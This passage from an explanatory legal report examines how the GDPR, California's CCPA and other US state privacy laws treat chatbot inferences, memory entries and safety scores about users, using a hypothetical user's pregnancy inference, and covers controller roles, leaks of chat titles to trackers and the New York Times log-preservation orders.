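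Austrian courts rejected that argument because the company had attached the estimates to particular people. One man, who was insulted that the algorithm had matched him with a party, won an order against further processing and also claimed €1,000 for his distress. Only the question of compensation reached the CJEU, which held in 2023 that a person must show harm from a GDPR breach to receive damages, although the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The Austrian rulings are more useful to Mara because they suggest that a company can't avoid the GDPR by calling a statement about a named person a probability.

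### A wrong guess still counts

If Mara turns out to have a stomach infection, the note about her pregnancy is false, but it is still personal data. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, which would make no sense if personal data had to be true by definition. In Nowak's case, the CJEU gave the example of an institute that mixes up two exam scripts and attributes one candidate's answers to another. The court treated the misattributed answers as inaccurate personal data about the second candidate, who could ask for a correction.

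In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU held that the prohibition on processing special-category data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. The prohibition therefore covers a false inference about Mara's health, even though a false statement can't literally reveal anything about it. This rule makes sense because a false note about pregnancy can do Mara as much harm as a true one if her employer reads it, and a company that could escape the stricter rules by being wrong would have less reason to be careful.

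The GDPR therefore covers mistakes like those people found in Monteiro and colleagues' study, if a provider stores them with a user's account. The law applies whether or not the data is accurate, though accuracy affects what the user can demand afterward.

### Who has to be able to identify the person

Information is personal data only if the person is identified or identifiable. The 2025 judgment addressed who must be able to identify the person. It arose from the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with a random code on each instead of a name. Only the board could match the codes to the people.

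The board had *pseudonymized* the data, which means it had separated the data from the details that identify people but kept those details elsewhere. Five people complained that the board's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The board replied that Deloitte had not received any personal data, because the firm could not tell who had written what.

The CJEU held that the same data can be personal for one organization and not for another. The comments were still personal data for the board, which held the key. They might not be for Deloitte, provided that it could not undo the pseudonymization or identify the people who wrote them by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information. The board had to tell people about Deloitte either way. The duty to inform arises when an organization collects the data, so it depends on whether the board could identify people then, not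 whether Deloitte could later. The judges sent the remaining issues back to a lower court.

An inference in a chatbot provider's own files is therefore almost certainly personal data. The provider stores Mara's memory entry under her account, with her email address and perhaps her payment details, so it can identify her even if the entry reads only "the user is pregnant".

Dash and colleagues' audit, in which GPT-4o found personal data in 28% of ChatGPT's memories, understates how many of them are personal data under European law. GPT-4o may have counted mainly names, places and other details that could identify someone on their own. But "User likes Nirvana" is also information about a person, and OpenAI can tell which person because the memory belongs to an account. By the legal test, nearly all the memories in the audit were therefore personal data in OpenAI's hands. The exceptions would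 be any that contained no information about a person.

The 28% may still be a rough guide to what a stranger could learn about identifiable people from entries leaked without account details. The audit's 7% figure for special-category data is probably also too low, because *OT* covers facts that a reader has to deduce. An entry saying that a user wants recipes for breaking the Ramadan fast would probably qualify, even though it doesn't mention the user's religion. There is no comparable argument, though, that the true figure for special-category data is close to 100%.

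If one of Mara's entries mentions her manager, the entry is also personal data about the manager, just as the comments on Nowak's exam script related to both Nowak and the examiner.

Whether a record is personal data can depend on who holds it. Suppose the provider sends an outside research group thousands of reasoning traces, with random codes in place of account details. The traces might not be personal data for the group. But if Mara's trace included her job and her town, and the group could identify her by comparing those details with a professional networking site, the traces would still be personal data for the group.

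The judgment does not settle whether the encrypted traces that app businesses store are personal data. Deloitte could read the comments but could not tell who wrote them, whereas an app business knows which user a trace belongs to but cannot read it. The cautious course is to treat the trace as personal data, because the provider can decrypt it when the business sends it back, and its contents can affect the next reply to Mara.

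### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the *Digital Omnibus*. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules* describes the package as an effort to reduce administrative burdens and give businesses more legal certainty. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for an organization that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission would also have gained the power to specify when pseudonymized data stop being personal for certain organizations.

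*EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission wanted the definition to take account of the CJEU's case law. The first part of the new text resembles the Banco Popular judgment, but the part about later recipients seems to go further. The CJEU had said that if an organization cannot link data to anyone but passes them to a recipient that may well be able to, the data count as personal for the purposes of that transfer. It was responding to the fear that pseudonymized data could escape the law as they moved between organizations.

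The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in general but firmly opposed the new definition, according to the GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. Many member states appear to have opposed it too, because a leaked draft of 20 February 2026 from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, dropped it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favored the reform, reported that a May draft still left it out, along with two of the Commission's other three main changes to the GDPR.

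The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymization. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-Omnibus. The Council and the Parliament have to agree on a common text before the law changes. The Commission's definition could in principle return, but for now the definition that the CJEU interpreted remains the law.

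Mara's provider can identify her, so the memory entry, safety score and age estimate in her account would remain personal data under both the Commission's text and the Council's. The two texts would differ on copies that the provider had stripped of account details and shared with others. Under the Commission's text, the research group that received coded traces could more easily have treated them as outside the GDPR, even if it planned to pass them to a company that could recognize Mara. The package also contains separate proposals on companies' legal grounds for reusing personal data to train AI, which do not concern the definition of personal data.

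### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. An earlier bill would have narrowed it, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not. The judgments in *YS* and *Nowak* remain part of UK law because they date from before the end of 2020, although the higher courts can depart from them. The later judgments in *OT* and the Banco Popular case do not bind British courts, but the courts may take them into account.

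Mara's memory entry would therefore be personal data in the UK as well as in France, but the stricter rules for health data might apply differently. In its guidance, the UK regulator gives weight to whether an organization draws a sensitive inference on purpose, which the CJEU considers irrelevant. A British provider whose model accidentally guessed that a user was pregnant could argue that the stricter rules don't apply, but a French provider could no longer do so.

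## How do California and other US states treat inferences?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Mara's rights over the note "Mara is pregnant" depend on where she lives. Congress has passed privacy laws for particular fields, such as health care, banking and online services for children under 13. The health law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers, but normally not to a consumer chatbot, even when someone asks it why they feel sick.

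Congress is not close to passing a general privacy law. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, described major bills that failed in 2022 and 2024 and a third, the SECURE Data Act, that had reached a House subcommittee hearing in June. At the hearing, Republicans wanted one national standard, and Democrats objected to overriding stronger state laws. Meanwhile, states have passed their own privacy laws. Sourcepoint's *Connecticut Bans Geolocation Data Sales* counted Vermont's, which takes effect in 2028, as the 24th. California passed the first, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2018.

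### The California clause

The CCPA applies to companies that do business in California and are either fairly large or trade heavily in personal information. It defines personal information as information that identifies, relates to, describes or could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or household. Its examples include inferences drawn from the other kinds of information listed "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile must reflect characteristics such as the person's preferences, behavior or abilities. According to Blanke (2022), no earlier US law had specifically included inferences in its definition of personal information.

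The clause left some doubt about whether companies must show people the inferences the companies had made themselves. Kevin Kiley, then a state assembly member, asked California's attorney general. Bonta and Lee (2022) answered for the attorney general's office in *Opinion No. 20-303* that a company must disclose these inferences unless it can show that an exception applies. California courts usually give such opinions weight but do not have to follow them.

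Bonta and Lee set two conditions. First, the company must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information on the CCPA's list, which is easy to satisfy because the list runs from names and purchases to online activity. That information can come from the consumer, a data broker or public records. Second, the company must use the inference to create a profile, or, as they also put it, to predict "a salient consumer characteristic". In their example, a business that works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver an order and then deletes it would not have to disclose the zip code as an inference.

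Kiley's letter had suggested that a company does not "collect" an inference it generates internally. Bonta and Lee disagreed because the right to know covers information collected *about* the consumer, not only *from* the consumer. In their view, a business that creates an inference about someone has collected information about them. The law's history supports this reading, though it stretches the ordinary meaning of "collect". The legislature passed the CCPA soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm used Facebook data to infer people's party and voting behavior. Bonta and Lee also noted that incorrect or outdated inferences about sensitive matters can be especially painful, giving pregnancy as their first example.

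Businesses worried that disclosing inferences would expose trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that the algorithm might be a trade secret, but the CCPA requires a business to disclose only what the algorithm produced about one person. A business that claims the inference itself is a trade secret has to prove it, and a blanket claim that something is "proprietary" is not enough.

The sentence "Mara is pregnant" seems unlikely to reveal any of the provider's secrets. The provider would have a better argument for withholding the full reasoning trace, since a competitor could use traces to train its own model. But the provider could still extract the sentence about Mara and give it to her.

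### A guess that stays in the trace

Suppose the model writes "she is probably pregnant" in its trace, uses the guess in one reply and never copies it anywhere else. The guess easily meets the first condition, because the model drew it from Mara's own message, but it is less clear whether it meets the second.

The provider would cite the zip code example, because the guess was also a temporary step in giving a customer what she had asked for. The word "profile" also suggests a description that a company builds up and reuses. Mara would answer that a zip code only identifies where to send a parcel, while pregnancy is clearly a salient characteristic. Bonta and Lee also wrote that an inference about a consumer's propensities becomes part of the consumer's profile, which suggests that a profile can begin with a single guess.

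The provider's argument seems stronger if the provider deletes the trace soon after the reply. It becomes much weaker if the provider keeps the trace and uses it in later replies, as happens by default within a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A guess in the trace then works much like a memory entry, which meets both conditions.

Mara could also argue that she doesn't need the inference clause, because the CCPA's list is not exhaustive and a stored sentence about her body "relates to" her with or without a profile. But this reading would make the words about profiles almost redundant, and courts try to avoid that. Bonta and Lee treated both of the clause's conditions as necessary. The GDPR has no profile condition, so a sentence in a trace could be personal data under the GDPR but fall outside the CCPA.

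Most of the other records are easier to classify. A profile summary is clearly a profile, and an age estimate predicts a characteristic. A safety score for an account predicts behavior, so it probably qualifies too. If the system scores one harmless conversation and never uses the score again, that score raises the same doubt as the trace.

### "Collected from the consumer"

Californians can currently see more of their data than they can delete. The deletion right, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers' Right to Delete Personal Information*, covers information that the business "has collected from the consumer". Mara can have her message about her symptoms deleted, but not the inference that she is pregnant, because the business did not collect that from her.

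Bonta and Lee's reasoning weakens Mara's case for deletion. They concluded that the right to know covers inferences because it applies to information collected "about" a consumer, not just "from" the consumer, but the deletion right uses "from". Mara could argue that the provider collected the inference from her indirectly, since it came entirely from her message. But that argument would give the two phrases nearly the same meaning for a chatbot and remove most of the contrast the opinion relies on. The better reading is that current law allows a business to keep its own inferences, although the business may choose to delete them.

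California has already changed the wording through SB 923, which the governor signed on 27 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *CA SB923* (2026). A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes the new right as covering any personal information about the consumer "which the business has collected", without the words "from the consumer".

The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, sponsored the bill mainly to deal with data that companies buy from third parties. CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) does not mention inferences. But the bill's new wording closely matches that of the right to know. If a business "collects" an inference by creating it under that right, it would be odd if the same were not true under the right to deletion. In January, CalPrivacy (2026) had said the aim was to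 let people delete all the personal information a business holds about them. From the new year, Mara should therefore be able to demand deletion of the memory entry. Businesses can still refuse in some cases, such as when they need the information to prevent fraud or comply with the law.

### AI systems and automated decisions

AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the CCPA that took effect in January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information. If a provider trained a model on Mara's chats and the model could reproduce facts about her, the model could contain her personal information.

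AB 1008 also helps clarify the status of the encrypted reasoning traces that app businesses store, because encrypting a record does not by itself exclude it from the definition of personal information. But the amendment kept the profile condition for inferences, and it does not explain how a company should delete one person's information from a trained model.

CalPrivacy's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about jobs, housing, lending, education or health care. Businesses must tell people before using it, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how it reached a result. The rules don't cover an ordinary reply to Mara, but they would apply if her employer let software use the note about her pregnancy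 to choose whom to promote.

The risk assessment rules cover more of ordinary chatbot use. Before a business processes sensitive personal information, which includes health information, it must assess the risks and decide whether they outweigh the benefits. It has until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. A provider that stores guesses about users' health would probably have to do this, but the assessment is for the company and the regulator, and Mara has no right to read it.

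A California user cannot sue a provider for ignoring her request to see or delete an inference. The CCPA lets consumers sue only over certain data breaches and leaves its other violations to CalPrivacy and the attorney general.

### Connecticut, Colorado and Utah

Connecticut's statute covers access more directly than California's. Since July 2026, it has given people the right to see "any inferences about the consumer" that a company derived from their personal data, even if the company didn't build a profile. The guess in Mara's trace would therefore be easier to obtain in Connecticut, if the provider still had it. A company can refuse access if it would reveal a trade secret.

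The 2025 amendments that created this right also extended the law to any company that processes sensitive data, however few customers it has. Kim's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* explains that companies must now disclose whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Connecticut also requires consent before a company processes data revealing a physical health condition, which would probably include the entry about Mara's pregnancy.

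It is less clear whether people in Connecticut can delete inferences about them. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) lets people delete personal data "provided by, or obtained about" them. It separately lets them delete certain profiles compiled from public sources, along with any inference generated from that material. A provider might argue that the first rule excludes inferences because only the second mentions them.

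The argument is not strong. The access right treats inferences as a kind of personal data, and the law's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information, so the legislature had a reason to address public-source profiles separately. Still, the legislature could have stated plainly that people can delete inferences drawn from their own messages. Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) advises companies to consider whether deletion requests cover derived data and inferences, particularly in profiles they publish or sell.

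In Colorado, a company normally needs consent to process sensitive inferences, such as a guess about someone's religion based on visits to a mosque. An article published by the IAPP describes the main exception. Under the regulations, a company doesn't need consent if it deletes the inference within 24 hours and meets other conditions, including that the purpose is obvious to a reasonable consumer and that the company doesn't share the inference.

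This rule works fairly well for people who use a chatbot. A model could infer that Mara is pregnant while answering her question, but the provider could not keep that inference in her memory file without asking her. The rule works less well for people who do not use the service. If the model inferred from Mara's chats that her manager had depression, the provider would need the manager's consent to keep that inference, but might have no way to contact them. The IAPP article makes a similar point about people whom an AI system receives information about only through others.

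Utah's law, as enacted in 2022, lets consumers delete only the data they provided to the company, so Mara could delete her question but not the guess.

| | Right to see inferences | Right to delete |
|---|---|---|
| California, until the end of 2026 | Yes, if the business used them to create a profile | Information collected from the consumer |
| California, from January 2027 | Same | Information collected about the consumer, with exceptions |
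| Connecticut | Yes, named in the statute | Data provided by or obtained about the consumer, and some public-source profiles |
| Colorado | Yes, named in the regulations | Personal data concerning the consumer |
| Utah | Not mentioned | Data the consumer provided |

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in every state. In several privacy cases, it has made companies delete both the data they obtained improperly and the models or algorithms they built with that data.

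The first well-known case about an AI product concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had developed with some users' photos. It also had to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from pictures of faces) of people who had not agreed to face recognition. The order therefore covered records that Everalbum had generated about its users, as well as the photos used to make them.

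In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete data that its weight-loss app had collected from young children without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms derived from the data. A 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was more about false inferences. The FTC alleged that the chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that staff had followed or accused some of them. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them and stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

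These were settlements, so no court decided how far the FTC's power extends. None of the three companies had to destroy a large general-purpose model. The FTC would need more than a wrong guess about Mara to seek such an order. It might have a case if her provider had promised not to train on her chats and then trained on them anyway. Even then, it would have to decide whether to seek deletion of a model also trained on millions of other people's data, or a narrower remedy. Mara could complain to the FTC, but she could not make it open a case.

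## Who has legal authority over the records: the user, the business customer or the provider?

Under European law, whoever decides what the note "Mara is pregnant" is for has most of the authority over it. That is the provider if Mara uses her own account, and normally her employer if she uses an assistant at work. Chatbot companies often tell users that they own what the chatbot writes for them, but this gives Mara much less authority over the note than it seems to.

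### What "you own the output" covers

OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms define output as what the user receives from the service based on their input, and transfer to the user any rights OpenAI has in it. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms do much the same for the "responses" its service generates. In its general terms, as revised in 2024, Google promises only that it won't claim ownership of original content that people generate with its services.

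The visible answer fits all three descriptions, but none of them mentions reasoning traces, memory entries or safety scores. Mara could argue that a memory entry is output because it is based on her message and she can read it in her settings. The provider could reply that the system wrote the entry for its own later use, not as a response to her. A hidden trace is harder to count as something she "receives", and a safety score harder still. Business contracts usually give the customer "customer content", meaning inputs and outputs, so it is equally unclear whether they cover these records.

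Winning that argument would not help Mara much. The companies transfer only the rights they have, "if any", mainly copyright. American courts have refused copyright to works with no human author, and copyright does not protect bare facts. Mara could own the sentence about her pregnancy and still be unable to stop anyone from acting on it. OpenAI's terms also let the company improve its services and enforce its rules using content that users own.

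The GDPR gives the main responsibility for a record to the controller, regardless of who owns the record. Regulators identify the controller by looking at who actually decides how the data are used, so a company doesn't become a processor just because a contract calls it one.

### Mara's own account

When Mara uses her own account, she decides what to type, but the provider decides that the service will have a memory, what the memory may contain, how long to keep safety scores and what else to do with the data. Her settings let her choose only among options that the provider designed. The provider is therefore the controller, and it needs a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses the data.

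The provider can also start using the records for new purposes. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for adults on two of ChatGPT's cheaper plans. Christakis found that OpenAI personalized the ads by default and, if the user had memory switched on, used past chats and stored memories to choose them. OpenAI thus decided that notes used to improve replies could also help sell things, though users could switch the personalization off.

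### Her employer's assistant

Suppose Mara types the same question into an assistant that her employer bought from the same provider. The employer signed the contract, so it is the customer and owns the output. If a memory entry counts as output, her employer owns the sentence "Mara is pregnant". Mara is still the data subject, and her rights under the GDPR do not depend on the contract.

The employer is normally the controller because it decided to offer the assistant and chose what staff should use it for. The provider is the processor and has to follow the employer's instructions. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that the company's privacy policy does not apply here and refers people to the business customer's policies instead. Mara would therefore have to send any request about the note to her employer. Asking for its deletion might draw it to the attention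 of the people she wasn't ready to tell.

Who controls deletion within a company can depend on its subscription plan. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explained that administrators set how long ChatGPT Enterprise kept conversations, while each user on the smaller Team plan decided whether to keep their own.

Being the controller does not entitle the employer to search chats for signs of pregnancy. Processing health data requires a specific legal exception. Consent is one, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely give it to their employer, because they may face consequences if they refuse. Another exception lets an employer process health data to meet its duties under employment law, such as arranging maternity leave, but Mara has not asked for leave.

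The employer may also be responsible for records it cannot inspect, such as a reasoning trace that the provider returns only in encrypted form. A controller is supposed to know what its processor does with people's data. In 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had broken data protection rules in its use of Microsoft 365, partly because its contract did not specify clearly enough what data Microsoft would collect and for what purposes. An employer that has never asked what an assistant infers about its staff could face the same criticism.

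The roles change again when the provider acts for itself. Suppose it runs a classifier over Mara's work chat to check for breaches of its usage policy. If the employer ordered the check, the provider is still a processor. If the provider runs the check on all customers to enforce its own rules, it has chosen the purpose and becomes a controller for that processing.

OpenAI's 2023 business terms allowed the company to use customer content to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies. One work chat is better seen as having two controllers, the employer for the title and memory entry and the provider for the safety score. The provider can use the resulting score to suspend the customer, which makes it hard to accept the argument that enforcement is simply part of the service the customer bought. Mara would have to ask each controller about its own records.

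If she had used her personal account on her office computer, the provider would again be the controller of the chat. California's CCPA divides the roles similarly between a "business" and its "service provider", and it covers employees as well as customers.

### People who never used the service

Suppose Mara also tells the chatbot that her manager is being treated for depression, and the system saves this. The GDPR does not apply to what people do for purely personal reasons, so Mara probably hasn't broken any rule by typing it, but the provider can't rely on that exemption.

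The provider also can't rely on its agreement with Mara to process data about her manager, because a contract can justify processing only the data of someone who is a party to it. For ordinary facts about other people, the provider will usually have to claim a legitimate interest and weigh it against those people's interests. Health data require more, typically explicit consent, and Mara can't consent on her manager's behalf.

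Applied strictly, this rule would make it risky for a chatbot to answer someone who asks how to support a depressed friend. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended that. A more workable approach would distinguish answering the question from storing information about the friend. The chatbot has to process the friend's illness to give useful advice, but it seldom needs to remember it a month later.

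The GDPR also requires companies to notify people whose data they obtain from somebody else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Even if the provider could reach the manager, a notice would reveal that Mara had been discussing them. The manager will probably never hear about the entry. Mara can switch off memory or delete the note, and her choices also determine what happens to her manager's data.

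### Titles that reach advertising companies

Some conversation data also reach companies that neither Mara nor her employer has dealt with. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, studied nine chatbot services in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, lists them as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI.

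In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues report that every service they studied included at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and they counted 44 outside organizations in all. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material from conversations, including web addresses, titles, prompts and screenshots, often with an identifier that could link it to a particular user.

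*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) traced how tracking scripts in the browser collect chat titles. These scripts routinely read the title of each page a person visits, which on a news site is just a headline. A chatbot site treats each chat as a separate page and gives it the title the model wrote, so the same script collects a summary of the user's question, even if nobody designed it to do so.

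Bekos and colleagues tested 42 services in May 2026, including some that specialize in health, law or education. They opened accounts, asked set questions, such as a request for a dentist in a certain neighborhood, and recorded the data the browser sent. Twenty-one services sent chat titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Of the 13 general-purpose services that leaked conversation content, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address. A tracking company could therefore have both Mara's email address and the title "Pregnancy and your employer".

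The researchers accepted every cookie request, so their results describe people who click "accept". Refusing may not help much. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 80.8% of the third-party services in the IMDEA study stayed active after the user rejected cookies. But that figure counts every service still running, whether or not it received anything from a conversation.

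The IMDEA team's first results, published in May, covered four of the services. ChatGPT sent the chat titles of logged-in free users to Google Analytics, whether or not those users accepted cookies. Anthropic had configured one of its trackers, Facebook's, to leave titles out, so providers can evidently prevent this kind of leak.

In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner objected that the May report sounded more dramatic than its evidence justified. The team had no proof that trackers read anyone's conversations, and a web address alone was not enough to open a ChatGPT or Claude chat. The objection is fair for whole conversations but matters less for titles, because the title of Mara's chat reveals its subject without anyone opening it.

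European law would probably hold a chatbot provider partly responsible for the data collected by an outside tracker it installs, because its position is much like that of the online shop in the *Fashion ID* case (2019). The shop's website had a Facebook "Like" button that sent visitors' data to Facebook. The CJEU held that the shop and Facebook were jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but that the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data later.

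All five providers that Christakis compared promise in some form not to sell user data, but an analytics company could still receive Mara's chat titles without a sale. In an American privacy suit, OpenAI has argued that the plaintiff consented to disclosure by accepting its terms and privacy policy. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company said these documents expressly inform users that third parties may receive their prompts. The GDPR would require more specific consent. Consent is especially doubtful for a title, because Mara could not know what the model would write.

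Oliveira and colleagues reported their findings to the providers and to data protection authorities, and Spain's authority has asked for a review at EU level.

### The New York Times orders

Courts can order a provider to keep or hand over records. In American civil cases, the usual test is whether the provider has the records in its possession, custody or control. This test applies even when the user owns the output.

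*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and courts later combined the case with similar ones from other news organizations and authors. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, partly to look for replies that reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. For more than four months, OpenAI had to keep many chats that users had deleted.

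The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It also covered businesses that built on OpenAI's models, unless they had a *zero data retention* agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts and responses. It did not cover Enterprise and education customers. If Mara had asked her question at home that summer and deleted the chat, OpenAI would have kept a copy, but the order would not have applied if she had used her employer's Enterprise account.

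The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue saving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named. OpenAI said the saved data was stored securely and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

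The publishers had meanwhile asked for a sample of older logs. They sought 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, dated from December 2022 to November 2024, and again left out business and education customers.

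District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that even conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could matter, because they might support OpenAI's fair use defense. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected users enough. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein thought the privacy interests in that case were much stronger than those of ChatGPT users, who had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

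That reasoning works better for prompts than for what a model adds to them. Mara volunteered her symptoms, but not the conclusion that she was pregnant. Removing her name from the log would leave that conclusion in the visible answer, perhaps beside details of her job that a colleague would recognize. The stipulation mentions only "output log data", not reasoning traces, memory entries or safety scores.

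The users had little voice in the dispute. They were not parties to the case, and Wang rejected at least one user's attempt to join it. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it also had its own reasons to keep the logs from the publishers. When OpenAI asked for the *Times*'s own AI logs, the newspaper could defend itself directly, and it argued that its lawyers would have to review more than 80,000 entries. The court estimated that this would take over 1,300 hours. Wang refused the request, mainly because those logs were not relevant to the central issue (Susskind, 2026, *Discoverability of AI Data*).

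OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company has complied with the order for the 20 million conversations by giving the publishers access under controls meant to stop them from copying or printing material unrelated to the case.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. The parties still had to discuss privacy safeguards for them (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). The publishers have also asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. By 2 November, they were waiting for a ruling that could decide the copyright dispute without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

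Courts can also order disclosure of one known person's records. In December 2026, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported that the judge ordered their release with most redactions removed.

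## Can users see, correct or delete what a model wrote about them?

Mara may struggle to see everything the provider holds about her, even though a court can order it to hand over her chats to strangers' lawyers. She can read and delete her memory entry in the settings. She would normally have to make a formal request under the GDPR to get a safety score or a sentence from a reasoning trace, and the provider might refuse part of it. Correcting a guess is harder than deleting it, because the right to correction works best when the record can be checked against a fact.

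### What the settings and downloads show

ChatGPT and Claude both let users read their saved memory notes, which are roughly the same text the model receives. OpenAI also includes ChatGPT's notes in the file that users can download.

Users can see less of the profile that ChatGPT now compiles from past chats. OpenAI shows them an incomplete summary, so the profile might mention a pregnancy even if the summary Mara sees doesn't. Asking ChatGPT to print what it holds, as Willison did, is not a reliable check, because a model can leave things out or make them up.

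OpenAI and Anthropic withhold raw reasoning even from developers, so an ordinary user's data download is unlikely to contain it. Neither company's public guides describe a setting for looking up a safety score.

The companies choose to offer these controls and can change them. The GDPR's rights apply whatever the settings page offers. Mara has to send her request to whichever company is the controller.

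### How far the GDPR's rights reach

Custers and Vrabec examined whether each of the GDPR's rights covers inferred data. Relying mainly on the law's wording, they concluded that the right of access covers such data in part, the right to erasure covers it, the right to correction does not, and the right to portability probably does not. They argue that this result defeats the law's purpose, because people who can obtain only the data they handed over learn nothing new from a request. They therefore favor a broader reading, with exceptions to protect companies' legitimate interests.

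Court rulings since then have moved some way toward that broader reading, at least for access. For Mara's records, the position is roughly this:

| Right | Reasoning trace | Memory entry | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sentences about her, with enough context to understand them | Yes | Probably, unless the provider can show a concrete risk |
| Correction | At most an added note | Yes, if someone can check the claim | Mainly if the score rests on a mix-up or wrong data |
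| Erasure | Yes, unless the provider still has a valid need for it | Yes | The provider can often refuse |
| Portability | No | Perhaps, if it repeats what she said | No |
| Objection | Depends on the provider's legal ground | Always for advertising, otherwise depends on the legal ground | Possible, but the provider can often override it |

### Access

The right of access lets people ask whether a company is processing data about them and get a copy of it. The GDPR's examples of such data include diagnoses and doctors' assessments. As Custers and Vrabec point out, doctors produce these, so the right must extend beyond what patients have said about themselves.

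In a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the CJEU held that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, with extracts from the surrounding document if the person needs them to understand the data. Mara could therefore ask for the sentence about morning nausea along with the words "she is probably pregnant", because she would need it to understand where the guess came from.

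Some of the most useful cases on machine-made records involve drivers in the United Kingdom who worked through Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, and asked for the data the companies held on them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023 and granted most of the drivers' requests, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

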